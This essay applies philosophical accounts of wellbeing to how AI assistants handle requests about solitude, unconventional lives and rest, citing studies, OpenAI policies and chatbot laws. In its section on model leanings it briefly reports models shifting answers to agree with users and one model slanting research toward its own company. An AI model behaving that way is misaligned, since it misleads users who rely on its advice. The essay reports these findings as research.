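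In the newest trial, *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (2026), Zhao, Wang and colleagues blocked AI assistants for 625 American ChatGPT users, for either 14 days or one day. Most of them used ChatGPT mainly for practical tasks. Compared with the one-day group, the two-week group saw more people in person and became less lonely by 0.10 standard deviations. Two weeks after the block ended, the difference in loneliness was 0.16. Some participants had asked friends or relatives for things they would otherwise have asked an assistant for, such as recipes. A quarter of the one-day group and 14% of the two-week group dropped out before the end, but the result held when the researchers adjusted for this.

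The four accounts lead to different judgements of that fortnight. People saw more of one another, which is a gain on any list that includes friendship. Their general mood did not change, so a hedonist can count only the small drop in loneliness. To a desire theorist, the $80 that the researchers offered for going without AI for two weeks suggests that people preferred to keep it. But they later reported using AI less than the one-day group did, so some may have changed their minds after trying life without it. Their usage logs did not clearly confirm the lower use.

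None of these groups closely resembles a person who lives alone and has declined all company for two months. Students have other students to text, and the UBC team suggests that bots may help more isolated people. The evidence on isolated people is limited. *A scoping review of generative AI and digital twins in tackling loneliness* describes a study of 291 older adults living alone, in which frequent users of an AI smart speaker were less lonely after two months, but participants had chosen how often to use it. *Effectiveness of AI-based conversational and socially assistive agents in older adults* pooled three small trials and found no significant effect, with an interval wide enough to include a large benefit or considerable harm.

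The signs are worse over a longer period. *Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) surveyed users of the companion service Character.AI twice, about a year apart, and found that sustained companionship use predicted less contact with people, which in turn predicted lower wellbeing. The study was observational, and only 439 of the original 1,182 users answered the second survey.

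### Rules against emotional reliance

OpenAI has written rules for cases where the assistant becomes a user's main companion. Its *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) defines the concern as exclusive attachment to the model at the expense of real-world relationships, wellbeing or obligations. OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of weekly users showed possible signs of heightened attachment, which would be 1.8 million people at 1.2 billion weekly users. The rule has since become part of the standard for every age group. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) says the model should not encourage "exclusive or dependency-forming relationships".

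In OpenAI's sample conversation, a user says they prefer talking to AI over real people. The model's reply thanks them, adds that "you deserve connection with others too" and asks what makes talking to it easier. The line about connection comes from an objective list account, since it treats connection with others as good for the user despite the preference they just stated. The question would suit any of the four accounts.

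OpenAI's automated graders scored the updated GPT-5 at 97% compliance with the rules on more than 1,000 deliberately difficult conversations, up from 50% for the previous version. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026) reports a newer test in which simulated users try to draw the model into bad replies over long conversations. GPT-5.6 Sol complied in 96.1% of its replies, compared with 98.9% for the model it replaced, a difference that was not statistically significant.

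These scores measure what the model writes, not whether users become lonelier. A model could score 100% and still answer every question a user would once have asked a neighbour, which is the kind of displacement Zhao and colleagues seem to have found. Experts also disagree about what a good reply is. Clinicians who judged replies in OpenAI's sensitive conversations agreed with one another 71% to 77% of the time.

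### Telling solitude from withdrawal

Psychologists use the term "social withdrawal" for solitude that comes from anxiously avoiding other people. The anxious person is withdrawing in this sense, the contented person is not, and the bereaved person might be. An assistant would have to use a few lines of text to tell the three apart.

Some ways of thinking are common among lonely people. *Cognitive Distortions Associated with Loneliness* lists mindreading, as in "they only invited me to be polite", and expecting catastrophe. Dolan (2025), in *Lonely individuals tend to view themselves as a burden to others*, reports that they tend to think poorly of what they contribute to relationships. But the first study recruited only from the loneliest quarter of 1,000 American adults, so it can't show how common these distortions are among other people.

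How the user describes the time alone may be more informative than how they describe the parties. *Threatened by others or by everything* found, in a study of 103 young adults, that lonelier people viewed both solitude and company more negatively. A plan full of things the user is looking forward to is therefore mildly reassuring. Just saying "I love my own company" is less reassuring, because in Weinstein and colleagues' study the people who most valued solitude were slightly lonelier than the rest.

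An assistant that relies on even a fairly good sign of withdrawal will often be wrong if few users are withdrawing. Suppose 100 of every 1,000 people who send this request are withdrawing, and a certain phrase appears in 60% of their messages and 15% of everyone else's. The phrase will then appear in messages from 60 people who are withdrawing and 135 who are not, so an assistant that treats it as a sign of withdrawal will be wrong more than twice as often as it is right. OpenAI makes a similar point about its detection of rare signs, comparing it to screening for a disease that affects one person in 10,000.

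A question about the task avoids much of this guesswork. The assistant can write the six messages and ask whether the user wants to leave any invitations open. The contented person can say no and move on to the kitchen. The anxious person might keep the smallest dinner, and the bereaved person might ask to decide about the birthday nearer the time. None of them has to explain how they feel. If the user comes back in week eight with six more invitations to decline, the assistant has a better reason to ask how the two months went than it had from the original message.

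## Trying the accounts on unconventional ways of living

Two months at home is a pause in an ordinary life. Some people ask an assistant to help arrange a whole life that most of their neighbours would never choose:

- A tax lawyer of 41 has spent every holiday for six years at a monastery and now wants to join it. They ask for a resignation letter and a plan for giving away their savings.
- A teacher of 29 doesn't want a partner or children. They ask for a plan covering housing, money and care in old age.
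- A former shop manager of 35 wants to do ten hours of paid work a week and live on very little. They ask for a budget.

None of them has asked whether the plan is a good idea.

### What each account would have the assistant add

As with overwork and solitude, the accounts differ only on what the assistant adds once it has done the task.

| Account | Lawyer | Teacher | Shop manager |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
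| Hedonic | "Here's the letter. How did your longest stay feel once the novelty had gone?" | "Here's the plan. I've kept money aside for the travel you enjoy." | "Ten hours covers it. Dropping the internet saves little and could make the evenings dull." |
| Desire-satisfaction | "Here's the letter. You want your sister provided for, so the plan does that first." | "Here's the plan, with a form naming who decides if you're too ill to." | "Ten hours covers it and leaves your mornings free for the garden, as you wanted." |
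| Objective-list | "Here's the letter. Will the order let you stay in touch with old friends?" | "Here's the plan. I've looked for housing near your friends." | "Ten hours covers it. Is there anything you'd like to learn or make with the time?" |
| Capability | "Here's the letter. The plan keeps your savings in your name until your final vows, so you could still leave." | "Here's the plan. It works on your income alone and still works if your life changes." | "Ten hours covers it. I've included the fee that keeps your licence current, so you could go back." |

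A hedonist has to forecast how each life would feel, and the person's own experience is usually the best evidence. The lawyer's six years of visits are better evidence than any average for monks, although the lawyer has never had to obey an abbot for a decade. An average for single people would reveal little about the teacher, just as averages reveal little about how a particular person experiences time alone.

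The desire account supports the lawyer most firmly, since the lawyer's wish concerns the whole shape of a life. Simply adding up desires gives an odd result for the shop manager. Suppose the satisfied desires in the old job had a total strength of 30 and the frustrated ones 14, for a score of +16. The simple life comes with fewer desires, all satisfied, for a score of +12. The job scores higher, even though the simple life gives the shop manager everything they want. Counting the share of desires satisfied reverses the result, with 100% against 68%, but it would also give the highest score to a life containing one trivial, satisfied desire. The whole-life version avoids both problems because it depends only on whether the shop manager wants to live this way.

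On the objective-list account, the result depends largely on which list is used. Finnis includes religion, so the lawyer gains a basic good by joining the monastery. Fletcher leaves religion out, so an assistant using that list would look for friendship and achievement inside the monastery instead. Most lists name close relationships without requiring a spouse or a child, though Parfit's examples include being a good parent. Even on a list that includes parenthood, the teacher lacks one good among several, as nearly everybody does. The index that VanderWeele and colleagues use is the most likely to count against the shop manager, because one version of it includes financial security.

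A capability theorist would ask whether each person could live differently. The lawyer and the teacher clearly could, but the shop manager's message doesn't give enough information to tell.

### The grass counter

In *A Theory of Justice*, Rawls (1999) tested his view of what is good for people on the case of a man who is clever enough to earn a living by solving hard mathematical problems but enjoys only counting blades of grass on lawns. Rawls held that a person's good depends on a rational plan of life. Mandle (2015), in *Counting principles*, explains that such a plan has to fit the principles of rational choice and be one the person would choose after full deliberation. Rawls concludes that the grass counter's good does lie in counting grass.

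Rawls adds that anyone who met such a person would first try other explanations, such as an early aversion to human company. The conclusion holds only if the person enjoys nothing else and nothing can change that. Rawls also thinks that people generally enjoy using their abilities more as the activity gets more complex, but he doesn't build this into his definition of the good, so counting grass can still be good for the grass counter.

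Hedonists reach the same verdict more directly, because counting is the only thing the person would enjoy. Desire theorists have to accept the verdict too, but they can explain the unease most readers feel by pointing out that we don't fully believe the story. Any real person who spent forty years on lawns would probably be bored, lonely or ill, and we react to that person rather than to the one Rawls described.

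An objective-list theorist can say that the grass counter has a poor life, perhaps with some pleasure but with hardly any friendship, knowledge or achievement. A perfectionist would add that mathematical talent is being wasted. These judgments match what most people think, but they don't show anyone how to improve the life. The grass counter can't enjoy the missing goods, and on a hybrid account like Parfit's, having them without caring about them might be worth nothing.

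On the capability account, Rawls's grass counter is unfortunate, however pleasant the counting is, because he can't enjoy anything else and so lacks options that most people have. The verdict depends on that inability, which Rawls stipulated. Someone who could enjoy mathematics or company but prefers counting grass has made a free choice.

An assistant asked for a spreadsheet of blades per square metre can't check any of these stipulations. It should build the spreadsheet. If its makers accept a list account of wellbeing, it might mention that botanists survey grassland in a similar way, which would connect the hobby to knowledge and to other people. The makers should also be slow to trust their own sense of what is pointless, because thirty years of singing psalms before dawn may look much like counting grass to someone with no religious belief.

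### Experiments in living

Mill argued that a society needs different "experiments of living" for the same reason that it needs different opinions. In his view, nobody knows enough about how to live, and people find out what a way of life is worth only when somebody tries it. He also thought that people differ too much for one way of life to suit them all. Even shoes fit only if they are made to measure or chosen from a large stock, and he thought people's minds differ more than their feet. Finally, he thought that judgment grows only with use, and that people who let custom choose for them never use theirs.

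Other people can learn from someone's unusual life, but none of the four accounts includes this benefit when applied to the user, because it goes to somebody else. An assistant that discouraged unusual lives could therefore usually be right about each user's own interests and still do harm overall. If one in a thousand of ChatGPT's 1.2 billion weekly users seriously considered an unusual way of living each year, and a mildly discouraging remark put off one in twenty of them, 60,000 fewer people would try one each year.

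People seem to act on what assistants tell them, though not blindly. *Tailored to you* (2026) cites research in which people reported following AI advice on health, careers and relationships after 20-minute conversations. It also cites an experiment in which few people adopted moral advice that came with bad reasons.

The closest evidence that assistants narrow people's choices is about taste. In *The Basic B**** Effect*, Matz, Klugescheid and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o choose repeatedly between two pages that each of 1,000 Facebook users already followed. Its picks were more popular than random picks from the same pairs, by 0.21 standard deviations for a generic agent that knew nothing about the user and by 0.08 for a personalised agent that had a profile. In a second study, 348 people chose films, books or podcasts. The generic agent's choices were far more mainstream than theirs (2.20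 standard deviations), while the personalised agent's were less mainstream (0.74). But in the Facebook study, the personalised agent kept each user to a narrower range of topics. An assistant that knew the shop manager well might respect the manager's taste for a simple life and rarely suggest anything that could unsettle it.

Assistants can also make experiments easier. The teacher may not know anyone who has grown old without a family, but can ask an assistant how such people manage. Mill's argument supports answering that question fully, but not nudging anyone into an odd life so that the rest of us can learn from it.

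### Whether models favour the usual life

There is little evidence on whether language models discourage people from staying single, having no children or working very little. Since 2025 researchers have studied what models advise on marriage, careers and everyday dilemmas, but none of the studies described here tested this, and their results are mixed.

*When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?* (Jeripity Venkata, 2026) found that AI advice on marriage leaned away from convention. The audit put ten dilemmas to Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash on behalf of users from ten countries. Two other models scored the 840 replies from 1 (strongly collectivist) to 5 (strongly individualist), and Jeripity Venkata compared the scores with survey answers from each country. On average, the advice was 0.76 points more individualist than local values. The gap was 1.85 for a wife whose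 husband wants her to give up her career, about 1.8 for an arranged marriage and 1.44 for an unhappy one. It was close to zero for someone torn between a religious gathering and a professional opportunity, the dilemma most like the lawyer's choice. The audit used only ten prompts and had to rescale the survey answers to match the scores, so the exact size of the gaps means little.

One comparison suggests that models are more cautious than people about advising someone to leave a relationship. *Recognition Without Authorization* (van Nuenen, 2026) tested four smaller models on 11,565 posts from a Reddit relationship forum. On a measure of how far a reply used the language of leaving rather than staying, the top human comments scored 0.58 and the models between 0.20 and 0.40. On 153 posts where at least 70% of comments favoured leaving, many of them about abuse or infidelity, the human score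 was 0.87 and the models' between 0.34 and 0.57. The forum's voters reward blunt advice to leave, so the gap may reflect Reddit as much as the models. It is also hard to tell whether the gap reflects a preference for couples or a reluctance to recommend any drastic step.

The results differ again when models are forced to choose. In *Growth First, Care Second?*, Chen, Choi and colleagues (2026) made GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp and Gemini 2.5 Flash pick one of two options in 5,728 dilemmas from Reddit. GPT-4o had already labelled the main value behind each option. All three models preferred exploration and growth to security, and connection came last. That preference could favour someone leaving a safe career for something new. Its effect is less clear for the shop manager, who wants less of a career and doesn't promise to grow.

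How models predict happiness matters more for the shop manager. In *Large Language Models Predict Human Well-being*, Pataranutaporn, Powdthavee and colleagues (2025) had four older models predict the life satisfaction of 64,000 people in 64 countries. The predictions were off by 1.57 to 1.80 points on average, compared with 1.37 for ordinary regression. The models exaggerated the harm of unemployment and gave too little weight to how free people felt. Both errors would make a life of little work look worse than it is. But the models also understated how much income matters, which would make a life on little money look better. Most unemployed people in a survey want a job, so even a perfect prediction for them might be wrong about somebody who doesn't.

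The conventional pattern is clearest when models write stories and descriptions instead of advice. *Purdah and Patriarchy* (Rinki, Raj and colleagues, 2025) analysed 100,800 texts that one older open model wrote in ten South Asian languages. The model's stories linked married Hindu men with words such as "love" and "happy", and single men with "lonely". In one test in *The Homogenization Problem in LLMs* (2026), a model continued a story about a nurse and "her partner", and about 99% of the couples were heterosexual. A model that writes such stories could still advise the teacher sensibly, but the stories show which lives it depicts when nobody specifies one.

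How users phrase a question may matter as much as any built-in leaning in the model. In *Can You Trust an LLM with Your Life-Changing Decision?*, Cahyono and Subramanian (2025) asked five models 100 questions about decisions such as having children and quitting work, then pressed them for agreement. When the user said they didn't want to take the step, some models' answers shifted against it more than 70% of the time, though o4-mini's mostly stayed the same. These models are now old, but if newer ones do the same, a teacher who announces a decision will get approval, while one who sounds unsure may get a different answer.

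An assistant's bias can also be hard to see. *Value Leakage* (2026) describes a user who is weighing a job offer and asks for relevant research but no recommendation. The model's choice of papers and the way it described them still favoured its own company. An assistant could slant the reading it gives the teacher in the same way, without commenting on their plan.

### Adaptive preferences

An assistant that never questioned an unusual choice would make another kind of mistake if the person had made that choice because they had no other options. The shop manager might have left a good job to live simply, or they might have applied for 200 jobs, heard nothing, and gradually stopped wanting one. In either case, they could write "I've never needed much."

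*Sour Grapes* (Elster 1983) illustrates adaptive preferences with the fable of the fox who can't reach the grapes and decides that they are sour. For Elster, this change happens without the fox noticing, unlike the deliberate effort, which the Stoics recommended, to want only what one can have. Sen used the idea to argue against judging lives by satisfaction. One of his examples is a survey taken near Calcutta the year after the Bengal famine of 1943, in which widows reported far less ill health than widowers, although widows were among the most deprived people there. *Adaptive preferences and women's options* (Nussbaum 2001) describes a woman who carried bricks at an Indian kiln for years, for less pay than men and with no hope of promotion, and accepted this as the way things were.

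Observers can easily see adaptation where there is none, and Khader discusses two ways this happens in *Adaptive Preferences*. People who seem to have adapted may have a different idea of the good life, or they may be making a sensible choice among bad options. If the only jobs near the shop manager pay badly and demand sixty hours a week, a manager who turns them down may still want the same things as before.

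Philosophers have proposed several tests:

| Test | What it asks about the shop manager |
| --- | --- |
| Freedom (Elster) | Were they free to live otherwise when they came to want this? |
| Reflection | Would they still want it if they knew how they came to want it? |
| Central capabilities (Nussbaum) | Are they unable to reach a minimum of something such as health or affiliation? |
| Flourishing (Khader) | Does the preference conflict with basic flourishing, did it form in bad conditions, and would it probably change in better ones? |

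Khader (2009) argues in *Adaptive Preferences and Procedural Autonomy* that tests based on autonomy pick out the wrong preferences and give public institutions poor guidance. Khader also argues that identifying adaptive preferences requires a theory of the good. If this is right, a company that wants its assistant to detect adaptive preferences needs at least a short objective list of goods, even if it chose another account of wellbeing.

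### Testing the person who wants little

On Elster's test, the shop manager who left a good job passes, and the applicant with 200 rejections fails. But a request for a budget doesn't include the user's employment history. If the assistant asked, "Did you have other options?", the answer could be sincere but wrong, just as Elster's fox sincerely believes the grapes are sour. The test can also misjudge someone whose history is known. Suppose the rejected applicant took up gardening, grew to love the quiet, and last month turned down a decent full-time job. Their preference fails the test because it began under constraint, even though they have kept it since becoming free to drop it.

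Khader's test has three parts, and the assistant can help with the first. It is drawing up the budget, so it can see whether the money covers food, heating and a dentist. If the money falls short, that is worth telling anyone, whether or not their wants have adapted to their circumstances. The assistant again lacks the history it would need for the second part. The third would require it to predict how this person's wants would change in better circumstances, and its prediction might only reflect its makers' opinion of simple living. A public institution can improve someone's circumstances and ask a year later what they want, but the assistant has only one conversation, perhaps with some memory of earlier ones.

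If the result is positive, the assistant does better to mention options the person may have thought were closed than to explain their preference to them. Telling people that they only want a simple life because they failed to get a better one is insulting, and they can't easily disprove it. Along with the budget, the assistant could mention that part-time bookkeeping pays more per hour than shop work, or that people on that income may qualify for help with rent. Someone who had given up on work might follow this up, while someone who likes living on little can ignore it or use it to earn the same money in seven hours.

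### Steps that cannot be undone

The lawyer's plan to give away their savings would be worrying even if they weren't joining a monastery. If they leave the order after two years, they can probably find another job, but the money will be gone. A hedonist will expect hardship, and a desire theorist will expect the lawyer to have wants they can no longer satisfy. Anyone who counts health or financial security as a good has a similar reason for concern, and on the capability account, giving the money away removes the option of returning to their old life.

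If the monastery is Catholic, the lawyer could wait four years before giving the money away. Canon law requires at least a year as a novice and three more under temporary vows before final ones, and members who must give up all their property do so at that last stage. Suppose giving the money away now is worth 5 points more to the lawyer than giving it away later, and leaving the order penniless would be 40 points worse than leaving with savings. Waiting is then better if the chance of leaving within those four years is above one in eight. The assistant can point out that waiting is possible without suggesting that the lawyer will fail.

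Models may already lean this way. *AI Financial Advice* (2026) finds that following models' advice would move most people towards standard economic prescriptions, including larger savings buffers. Keeping a buffer is conventional advice, but the reason for it also applies to unconventional lives, and the shop manager needs one more than most people do.

Mill argued that a bystander may pull someone back from a bridge known to be unsafe if there is no time to warn them, because they don't want to fall into the river. If there is only a risk, the bystander should warn them and let them decide. Mill would not extend this freedom to selling oneself into slavery, because that gives up all future freedom. Giving away savings gives up far less. By this reasoning, the assistant should mention the four years once and then, if the lawyer still wants it, write the plan.

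Some people want to take a step because it is irreversible. An easy exit may weaken a vow, and the lawyer may feel that keeping money in reserve means not really joining. Advice to stay flexible isn't neutral for such a person, which is another reason to give it only once.

Concern about permanence can also disguise disapproval. The teacher has probably heard "You may change your mind" many times, yet few people would say it to a colleague who was planning to have a child, which is as permanent as anything people do. A company can check for this bias by sending its assistant a request like the teacher's and one from someone planning to have a child, then comparing the warnings. The teacher's current plan is reversible, so the assistant has nothing to warn them about. If they later ask about sterilisation, the assistant should say that it is usually permanent, as any doctor would.

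## Norms about rest in different cultures

A rest norm is a shared expectation in a society or group about when and how much people should rest from work. Taking a month off in August or working on Saturdays is ordinary in some countries and odd in others, though a ten-hour working week would look odd almost anywhere. An assistant with users in every country needs a policy on how far such norms should affect its replies.

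### How much people work and rest

| Country | Average hours worked, 2023 | Legal minimum of paid leave |
| --- | --- | --- |
| United States | 1,799 a year | None in federal law |
| Italy | 1,734 a year | Four weeks |
| Japan | 1,611 a year | 10 days after six months, rising to 20 |
| Germany | 1,343 a year | Four weeks |
| China | About 49 a week | 5 to 15 days, depending on years worked |

The annual figures come from the OECD and cover everyone in work, except China's, which comes from its National Bureau of Statistics and covers only employees of enterprises. Japan's average is lower than Italy's partly because so many Japanese employees work part-time. Full-time staff in Japan average well over 1,900 hours. The OECD advises against using its figures to compare levels between countries, because national sources differ.

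Leisure is harder to measure, and the OECD's Better Life Index relies on older time-use surveys. In its figures, full-time workers spend 16.5 hours a day on leisure and personal care, including sleep, in Italy, 14.6 in the United States and about 14 in Japan. Workers also don't always take the leave they are legally entitled to. In the Japanese labour ministry's survey for 2023, employees used about 11 of their 17 days on average, a record high.

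### Where the norms come from

The sabbath is among the oldest rest norms still in force, and the Hebrew Bible gives two reasons for it. In Exodus, people rest on the seventh day because God did. In Deuteronomy, they rest because they were once slaves in Egypt, and their servants must rest too. Neither reason depends on people being tired. Observant Jews stop work at sunset on Friday even when the work is going well, though Jewish law lets people break the sabbath to save a life. Because everyone stops together, the day also gives people company that a day off alone would not. Germany's constitution still protects Sundays partly for this kind of reason, as days of rest and "spiritual elevation".

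In Japan, death from overwork is called *karoshi*, and a 2014 law made preventing it a duty of the state. A 2018 reform limited overtime to 45 hours in a normal month and to just under 100 even in busy months. When Sanae Takaichi won the leadership of the governing party in October 2025, she told its members of parliament that she would abandon the phrase "work-life balance" and would "work, work, work, work and work". As prime minister, she asked her labour minister to consider loosening the limits on hours. Lawyers for the families of karoshi victims protested. When she accepted a national phrase-of-the-year prize for her slogan, she said she had not meant to encourage overwork.

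In China, many technology companies expected staff to work from 9 a.m. to 9 p.m. six days a week, a schedule known as 996. Jack Ma, the founder of Alibaba, called it a blessing in 2019, while programmers were organising an online protest against it. Even with two hours of breaks a day, 996 means about 80 hours of overtime every four weeks, and Chinese law allows 36 a month. In August 2021 the Supreme People's Court and the labour ministry published ten model disputes to guide judges and arbitrators. In one, a courier company had dismissed a new employee, Zhang, for refusing to work 996. Arbitrators held that the company's schedule was illegal and awarded Zhang 8,000 yuan, one month's pay. The schedule was already illegal before the disputes were published, although people often describe their publication as a court ban on 996. The court told employers that the existing law applied to them,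 but this did not ensure that they would obey it.

Right-to-disconnect laws deal with work messages outside working hours, and they differ in who has to act. Since 2017, France has required companies with at least 50 employees to negotiate the matter with staff. Australia lets employees ignore such messages unless ignoring them is unreasonable, so the protection depends on employees being willing to leave a boss's message unanswered. The Australian rule has covered small businesses since August 2025. Portugal puts the duty on employers, who must not contact staff during rest periods except in emergencies. A right-to-disconnect bill in California failed in 2024.

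### What people say they value

Experiments come closer to measuring what people admire and want than laws do, since laws record what legislators agreed on. In *Conspicuous Consumption of Time* (2017), Silvia Bellezza, Neeru Paharia and Anat Keinan had Americans and Italians read about a 35-year-old man who either worked long hours with a full calendar or led a life of leisure. The Americans rated the busy man higher in status, while the Italians rated the man of leisure higher. The Americans seemed to infer that the busy man was competent and in demand. But participants were judging a stranger's status, so the experiment doesn't show how much either group wanted to work.

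In *Cultural Variation in Affect Valuation* (2006), the psychologist Jeanne Tsai, with Knutson and Fung, studied the feelings that students in the United States and Hong Kong wanted to have and the feelings they actually had. European Americans valued excited states such as enthusiasm more than Hong Kong Chinese students did, and calm states less. Asian Americans valued both. Culture was a better predictor of the feelings students wanted than of the feelings they had, while the reverse was true of temperament. An assistant that uses exclamation marks whenever a user finishes a task is therefore aiming for a feeling that some users value more than others do.

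*Happiness Maximization Is a WEIRD Way of Living* (Krys et al., 2024) argues that wanting as much happiness as possible is mainly an ideal of rich Western societies, and that many people elsewhere would consider a more moderate level best. *Family First* (Krys et al., 2023), a study of 49 cultures, found that people generally valued their family's happiness above their own, though to varying degrees. A hedonist can answer that an ideal may be correct without being popular, and that an ascetic who distrusts pleasure still benefits from it. That answer defends the theory but doesn't help a company much, because an assistant built to maximise each user's own happiness would pursue something many users don't put first.

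### What a norm is evidence of

Suppose an assistant learns that nobody in the user's office takes a full week off. Accounts of wellbeing differ on what this reveals about the user's situation.

For a hedonist, the norm affects how a holiday would feel. Suppose a week away is worth +1 for each of its 112 waking hours, or +112 in total. If the user's guilt about letting their colleagues down takes 1.2 points off every hour, the total falls to about −22. The norm has changed which choice is pleasant, but in every office pleasant experience is still the only thing that counts. Feldman's version of hedonism gives the norm slightly more influence, because a person's attitudes determine which sensations are pleasant. Somebody raised to prize calm may get less pleasure from the thrill of a roller coaster than somebody raised to prize excitement.

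On the desire-satisfaction account, a cultural norm about rest can change what is good for a person. Two employees with the same health, family and job may differ only because one grew up among people who despised idleness and now wants to work through the summer, while the other does not. A desire theorist has to say that working through the summer is better for the first employee and worse for the second. The informed-desire version of the account often gives the same result, because people would keep many of the desires they absorb from their surroundings even if they knew the facts.

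An objective list has the same items everywhere, and local norms affect only the form they take. Friendship may mean drinks with colleagues in one city and Sunday lunch with cousins in another. Laukkonen and colleagues accept that the ingredients of a good life may vary with culture, even though researchers' measures of it converge. An assistant that recognised only the first form of friendship could easily tell a user who has Sunday lunch with cousins that they needed to make time for friends.

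On the capability account, a norm is a social conversion factor, like the neighbours who won't tolerate women cycling. It makes an option harder to take. Sen borrows an example from Adam Smith, who observed that an English labourer of the time would be ashamed to appear in public without a linen shirt. The capability to appear in public without shame is the same in every country, but what it requires depends on local custom. Similarly, an employee whose contract gives 20 days of leave may be able to take only five without losing a promotion. Sen also wants the public to choose which capabilities matter, so a norm could help set the standard itself if people had openly debated it, but not if managers had imposed it.

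A company needs something like the desire account if it wants local norms to determine what is good for users, and not only what they feel or can realistically do. Under the other accounts, the assistant can take a norm seriously without agreeing with it.

### One request from three cities

A user's location is much better evidence of the law that applies to them than of their character. Three employees, in Osaka, Milan and San Francisco, might each send the message "Cancel my week off in June and tell my manager I'll be in." An assistant that guessed at their characters from each city's reputation might praise the Osaka user's dedication, remind the Milan user to enjoy life, and treat the San Francisco user's message as routine.

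| City | A fact that may matter | What the assistant could add |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Osaka | Employers must ensure that staff entitled to ten or more days' leave take at least five a year | "If this was your only leave this year, your employer will need you to take five days at another time." |
| Milan | Staff must normally take two of their four weeks in the year they earn them, and can't swap them for pay | "You'll still need to take this week later, so I can suggest dates." |
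| San Francisco | Nobody has to offer paid holiday, but earned days count as wages | "You keep the days you've earned, though check whether your employer caps how many you can build up." |

Each addition is true whatever the user thinks about rest, and the user can ignore it. All three users get the cancellation and the message they asked for. The accounts differ much as they did over the founder's 80 hours. A list theorist would want to know whether the week was a trip with family. A capability theorist would want to know whether the manager had pressed the user to cancel, and could have the assistant offer a version of the message that proposes new dates. The user in Milan loses nothing by being offered this version, and it may be the only way for the user in Osaka to keep the week off.

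Even if cities really do differ, we could infer little from that about these three people. Suppose researchers scored how much people want time off and found averages of 6.5 in Milan and 5.5 in San Francisco, with a standard deviation of 2 in both. That would be a sizeable gap for cross-cultural research. But if the scores followed a bell curve, a randomly chosen San Franciscan would still want time off more than a randomly chosen Milanese about 36% of the time. The user in Milan may also be a Californian working there for two years.

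Even with perfect data on how people behave, an assistant could wrongly assume that they endorse the norms they live under. In *I Want to but I Won't* (2017), Takeru Miyajima and Hiroyuki Yamaguchi surveyed 299 Japanese male employees about paternity leave. The men overestimated how negatively other men saw it. Among those who favoured leave, the men who thought others disapproved wanted it as much as the rest but were less willing to take it. A second survey, of 425 men, found the same. An assistant could correctly learn from Japanese workplaces that fathers don't take leave, but it would be wrong to conclude that they don't want it. If it then told a new father that leave was unusual, it would reinforce the misunderstanding that kept him at work.

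The 996 schedule (9 a.m. to 9 p.m., six days a week) is a clearer case, because the programmers who worked it said publicly that they hated it. Calling long hours "part of the culture" in China would mean siding with Jack Ma, who defended the schedule, against those programmers. But some people do embrace a demanding norm. An observant family that keeps the sabbath strictly would be insulted to hear the practice called a burden they had adapted to.

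### Cultural bias in language models

Models have leanings that may not match those of the user's country. *Cultural Bias and Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models* (Tao, Viberg and colleagues, 2024) compared the answers of five OpenAI models, from GPT-3 to GPT-4o, to ten questions from international values surveys with those of people in 107 countries and territories. All five models answered most like people in English-speaking and Protestant European countries. Telling the later models to answer as somebody from a particular country moved their answers closer to that country's in 71% to 81% of cases. Jeripity Venkata's 2026 audit of newer models found a similar lean towards individualism in advice on marriage and careers.

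Naming a country brings the model nearer to a national average, but this improvement is less useful to an assistant than it sounds. An assistant that relied on it for the user in Osaka would deliberately make the mistake described above.

The language of the conversation also matters. In *Cultural Tendencies in Generative AI*, Lu, Song and Zhang (2025) gave GPT and ERNIE, a Chinese model, the same psychological tests in English and Chinese. Both models put more weight on a person's ties to others and on context when answering in Chinese than in English. A user in Milan who switches from Italian to English to ask about the cancelled week might get slightly different advice about the same job.

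Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) doubt that such tests measure anything stable. In *Randomness, Not Representation*, they show that trivial changes, such as how a question presents its answer options, can shift a model's apparent values by more than the differences between real cultures. A model's leaning on one questionnaire also did not reliably predict its leaning on another. This seems a good reason to distrust any precise score of how "Western" a model is. It gives companies little reassurance, though, because advice that varies with the wording is no better for users than advice with a steady bias. None of these studies asked models about rest, so it is unknown whether an assistant would treat the three cancelled holidays differently.

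### The same reminder for everyone

A company can avoid guessing each user's cultural norms about rest by giving everyone the same reminder to take a break. OpenAI did this in August 2025, when it began using a pop-up to ask ChatGPT users in long sessions whether it was a good time for a break. Users could dismiss the pop-up with one click. OpenAI did not publish how long a session had to last to trigger a reminder, and said it would keep adjusting when and how the reminders appeared.

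Legislators have since set intervals of their own, mostly for companion chatbots, which people talk to for company. In New York, *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1702* (Public.Law, 2025) requires operators to tell users that they are not communicating with a human, once at the start and then at least every three hours. The rule doesn't mention breaks, but the state's announcement, *Governor Hochul Announces Safeguards for AI Companions Operating in New York State* (carried by Flack Broadcasting), presents the notices as a way to "interrupt extended use".

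California's current rule, in Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22602*, requires operators to remind users to take a break every three hours, but only users they know are minors. A new act, in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026), will soon replace it. By default, the act limits users under 18 to one hour per session and two hours a day, and only a parent can change these limits. Lecher (2026) reports in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media* that OpenAI supported the act.

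China's measures cover services that imitate a human personality and maintain an emotional relationship with the user. Article 18 (translated into Japanese in City-Yuwa's *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法*, 2026) requires providers to remind users to watch their time after every two hours of continuous use. Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) applies this duty to users who show signs of dependence. But the full text states the duty in a separate sentence without that condition, and Just Security's *China’s First AI Companion Rules Draw a New Line Between Tools and Relationships* also reads it as covering users of all ages, dependent or not.

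The table shows what each law would require if somebody talked to a companion chatbot without stopping from 8 p.m. to 1 a.m.

| Law | Whom it protects | Status in early December 2026 | During the five hours |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| New York | Users of any age | In force since 5 November 2025 | A notice at 8 p.m. and another by 11 p.m. that this is not a human |
| California, current | Known minors | In force since 1 January 2026, with repeal enacted | A reminder by 11 p.m. to take a break |
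| California, new | Under-18s | Limits start on 1 July 2027 | The session ends at 9 p.m. |
| China | Users of any age | In force since 15 July 2026 | Reminders at 10 p.m. and midnight to watch the time |

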